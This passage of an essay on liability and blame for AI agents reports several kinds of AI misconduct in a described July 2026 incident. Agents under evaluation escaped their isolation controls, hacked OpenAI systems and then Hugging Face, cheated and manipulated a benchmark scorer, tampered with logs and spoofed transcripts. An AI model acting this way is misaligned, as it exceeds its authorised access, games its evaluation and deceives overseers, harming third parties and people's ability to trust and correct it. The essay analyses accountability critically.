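Criminal law is harder to apply because it often requires intent. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people from intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. If a company's agent breaks into a computer without the company's knowledge, nobody may have intended the break-in in the sense the law requires. The law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).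 So Matthias's gap does exist in this part of the law, though legislators can close it by requiring something less than intent.

On 1 October, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators liable for some hacking by AI agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against hacking if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking.

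The test for operators is puzzling because it appears to make the agent the reckless party. People are reckless when they know of a serious risk and take it without a good reason. To decide whether an agent was reckless, a court might have to find out whether the agent had represented the risk internally, which researchers are only beginning to be able to do. Or it could ask whether a person who did the same things with the same information would have been reckless. It could then apply the test without deciding whether the agent knew anything.

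The bill was still pending in November 2026, when Dickinson Wright described it. If Congress does not pass it before a new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They may be more willing to regulate AI companies, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected new restrictions on the industry.

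### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

The legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay divide the problem into status (whether an AI system is a legal person), attribution (whom the law should treat as having done what the system did) and governance (who must supervise it and how). In Moffatt's case, the chatbot had no legal status, the law attributed its answer to the airline, and the airline should have taken more care over what it told customers. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A four-year-old is a legal person, but her parents may still have to supervise her, and the law has decided for centuries who pays for a dog bite without treating dogs as persons.

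Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have taken dogs as their model. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. This gives four categories, named after animals that medieval English law treated differently or their modern counterparts:

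| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot that gives businesses bad legal advice | Fox: a freely available model that thousands of people have copied and altered |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create further agents |

Owners would compensate people for the mistakes of Pomeranians, and regulators would watch pit bulls more closely. The law would largely tolerate foxes. Governments would try to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests holding wolves themselves liable, as the law does corporations, if they cannot be traced to a human, and compensating victims from insurance pools or public funds. He also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. A bill in the House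 of Representatives with a similar purpose would direct a federal agency to write standards that help companies find out who is behind the agents on their networks, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Attributing responsibility for what an AI agent did sometimes depends on a rather simple causal fact about which company ran it. If nobody can discover that, we can't apply any norm about owners, however clear the norm is. But we can identify the company without knowing why the agent acted as it did, just as we can read a dog's tag without knowing why the dog bit someone.

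The categories are less helpful when an agent with an owner escapes. OpenAI had built the agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and was running them on its own computers, so in the terms of the analogy they were escaped pit bulls with a known owner. Harvard Magazine instead treats the intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario, because the agents surprised the people who had made them.

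### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got round its controls. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the attack. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later counted more than 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

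OpenAI's early explanation was that the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the evaluation problem. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking in Hugging Face's data for answers that would help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

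OpenAI gave a fuller account in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a highly capable research model that the company had never released, and says the models involved were operating under reduced safeguards. It calls their actions "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks, meaning that they pursued something other than what their developers wanted.

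METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found a somewhat different motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they apparently carried out the attack to learn how the scoring program worked.

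The disagreement about whether the agents wanted the answers or wanted to understand the scorer is between two reason explanations, and it matters for preventing another attack. If they wanted the answers, OpenAI might hide the answers better. If they wanted to understand the scorer, hiding the answers would achieve little, and OpenAI would have to change how it trains models or what it rewards them for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. But Hugging Face had the same complaint against OpenAI whichever motive the agents had.

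Only people and companies were called to answer for what AI agents did. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley disagreed with much of his own party at a Senate hearing by calling for new regulation. After several incidents, a non-profit group sued OpenAI under California's law on computer access, arguing that the company could not escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a complaint that also covers the safety of ChatGPT for consumers. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI defended itself against the non-profit group by pointing to its published technical report, its decision to slow development, and a model it had held back for safety reasons. This defense concerns how responsibly people at OpenAI behaved, not what went on inside a model.

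### What OpenAI had reason to expect

OpenAI probably could not have predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face on those particular days, so on a strict reading of Matthias's first step, it was not responsible. But a harm can be foreseen without its details, as when a hospital foresees that extended shifts will cause errors without knowing when each one will happen.

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains strong evidence that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report says that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in the company's research systems in May, more than two months earlier. Models had exploited security flaws and broken out of their testing environments before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company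 missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on them. English common law traditionally held the owner of a tame animal liable for a bite if he knew it was inclined to bite. By this standard, the events in May matter more than the agents' motives in July.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also bears on whether the company took reasonable precautions. According to one of its headings, the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is evidence that the company had a suitable precaution available and did not use it. OpenAI could reply that testers can't measure how dangerous a model is with every safeguard switched on. That is reasonable, but turning safeguards off gives the company more reason to make sure that models under test cannot reach anyone else's computers.

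The explanation of the intrusion affected who should answer for it and how severely. If the agents had never misbehaved before and had escaped through a flaw no competent engineer could have found, OpenAI would still have owed Hugging Face an apology and probably compensation, but would have been much less to blame. The proposed Act would make the same distinction through its test of what a developer had reason to know.

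So it matters who investigates and what they are allowed to examine. Three investigators from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week is the right one for studying how the agents organised the attack, but the two months before it are more relevant to what OpenAI should have expected. For those months, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

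Readers on the forum LessWrong criticised these terms. One, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, wanted companies to give outsiders the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The Board is built on a version of the two-questions view. It investigates what caused an accident and does not assign blame, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. The courts decide separately who was at fault, but they need many of the same facts.

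Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of AI developers, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). If she is right, a rule that makes developers liable only for harms they could have foreseen will give them a motive not to investigate their models closely. The words "had reason to know" in the proposed Act reduce this problem, because a company can have reason to know something it has avoided finding out.

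### Whom people blame

Most people who judge these cases, including jurors and voters, are not lawyers and may see them differently than lawyers do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional theft. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could blame both fully.

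Fifty people read the basic story. They rated the AI as much more of a cause than the user (80 against 42) and as more to blame (78 against 45). They also thought that the AI was better able to foresee the losses. In later studies, the researchers varied who chose what, with between 50 and about 80 people reading each version. The average ratings of blame were:

| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
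|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI decides to seek money and chooses hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| AI tells human to make money; human chooses hacking | 25 | 94 |

People evidently cared who had chosen to hack as well as who did the hacking. But they judged humans more severely than AI systems for the same conduct. An AI that carried out an order to hack received an average blame rating of 47, while a human who did the same received 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think of an AI as less able to refuse. This resembles a partial exemption in Strawson's sense, since people who had completely exempted the AI would have given it no blame.

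It's not clear what the participants meant by blaming the AI. When it chose to hack, they rated it almost as high for blame (74) as for causing the losses (80), so some of them may have blamed it only as one blames a storm for a shipwreck. The gap was wider when the AI was following an order (47 for blame and 62 for causing the losses), which suggests that at least some of them meant more by blame than causation.

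Another study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants held the company highly responsible for causing the losses, and about equally so in both versions. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the company as about as much of a cause as the AI that did the hacking. They held a human organisation responsible even though it had not chosen the theft and was far removed from it, so they did not behave as if there were a responsibility gap.

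In the last and more worrying study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system, although the user's conduct was the same. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and their average ages were 45 and 38. But if the effect is real, a company's lawyer could make a human client seem less guilty by showing the jury a more detailed diagram of the AI.

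### Blaming the machine

Participants in an experiment can blame an AI, but could it ever deserve blame? The way people blame one another suggests what this would require. Someone who complains to a friend about a broken promise expects the friend to understand why breaking it was wrong, to reply with an excuse or an apology, and to act differently in future because she understands this.

There is some evidence that language models can do something like the first. In an excerpt from the agents' message board quoted on LessWrong, one agent concluded that another was doing something malicious and declined to take part. A reader there wanted to know the agent's name so that people could honour it. But an agent can apply the word "malicious" correctly without caring whether anyone comes to harm, as may have been true of Robert Harris. We would learn more by testing whether such agents also refuse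 when the victim is unusual, the wording is different, and nobody is likely to read what they write.

A model can write a moving apology in a few seconds, but experiments on models' reports about their own reasoning show that what it writes may have little to do with what caused its behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, even the records of the agents' work were unreliable, since noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

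The greatest difficulty at present is making a change last. If a manager reproaches the hospital's agent for not consulting a pharmacist, the agent may do better for the rest of that conversation, but the model's weights stay the same, and the next conversation may begin as if nothing had happened. Engineers can store the reproach as a note for the agent to read each time, or retrain the model. Retraining changes the weights, but in Dennett's terms it may be closer to tampering than to persuasion, because the model need not see the point of the complaint in order to change. The distinction is not absolute, since parents train children before they can reason with them, and an agent that read the manager's note, saw why it was right and applied it to new cases would be responding to a reason.

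It is also unclear what we would be blaming. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and many of them probably ran on the same model. We could blame each agent, but most of them stopped running long ago. If we blame the model instead, we may also be blaming the agent that refused to join in.

Some philosophers think these difficulties can be overcome. List has argued that AI systems, like companies, could in principle be fit to be held responsible. Floridi and Sanders took a middle position in 2004, holding that an artificial agent can be accountable for a harm without being responsible for it, and that people could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. But people also modify or disconnect a faulty lift, so this kind of accountability seems compatible with what Strawson called the objective attitude, and it's doubtful that it amounts to more than repair.

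Schmitz and Bryson reject the idea for government offices. They argue that a system of accountability works only on those who respond to penalties. Officials do, because they want to keep their jobs, be promoted and stay out of prison, which would take years from a limited life. An AI agent has no comparable stake in what happens to it. A developer could train an agent to avoid whatever its instructions call a penalty, or train it not to, so its response would depend on the people the system was supposed to hold to account. This is a good argument against relying on punishment, but a weaker one against Pereboom's moral protest, which requires only that wrongdoers respond to reasons.

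A more practical objection is that blaming the machine can shield people. Air Canada's argument would have left Moffatt with a claim against a chatbot that owned nothing. In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that if robots became legal persons, people could use them in the same way to escape liability. Weinstock's suggestion to treat ownerless agents like corporations carries the same risk, because a company might benefit from its agents becoming ownerless. Insurance pools would at least pay the victims, but they would not make anyone explain what went wrong.

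The objection is about how people would use the idea that an AI is responsible, and it doesn't show that the idea is false. One party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A man who hires a killer is no less guilty because the killer is guilty too. If an AI agent one day understood what it had done to a company like Hugging Face and could answer for it, the people who had seen the warning signs in May and run it anyway would still have to answer for running it.
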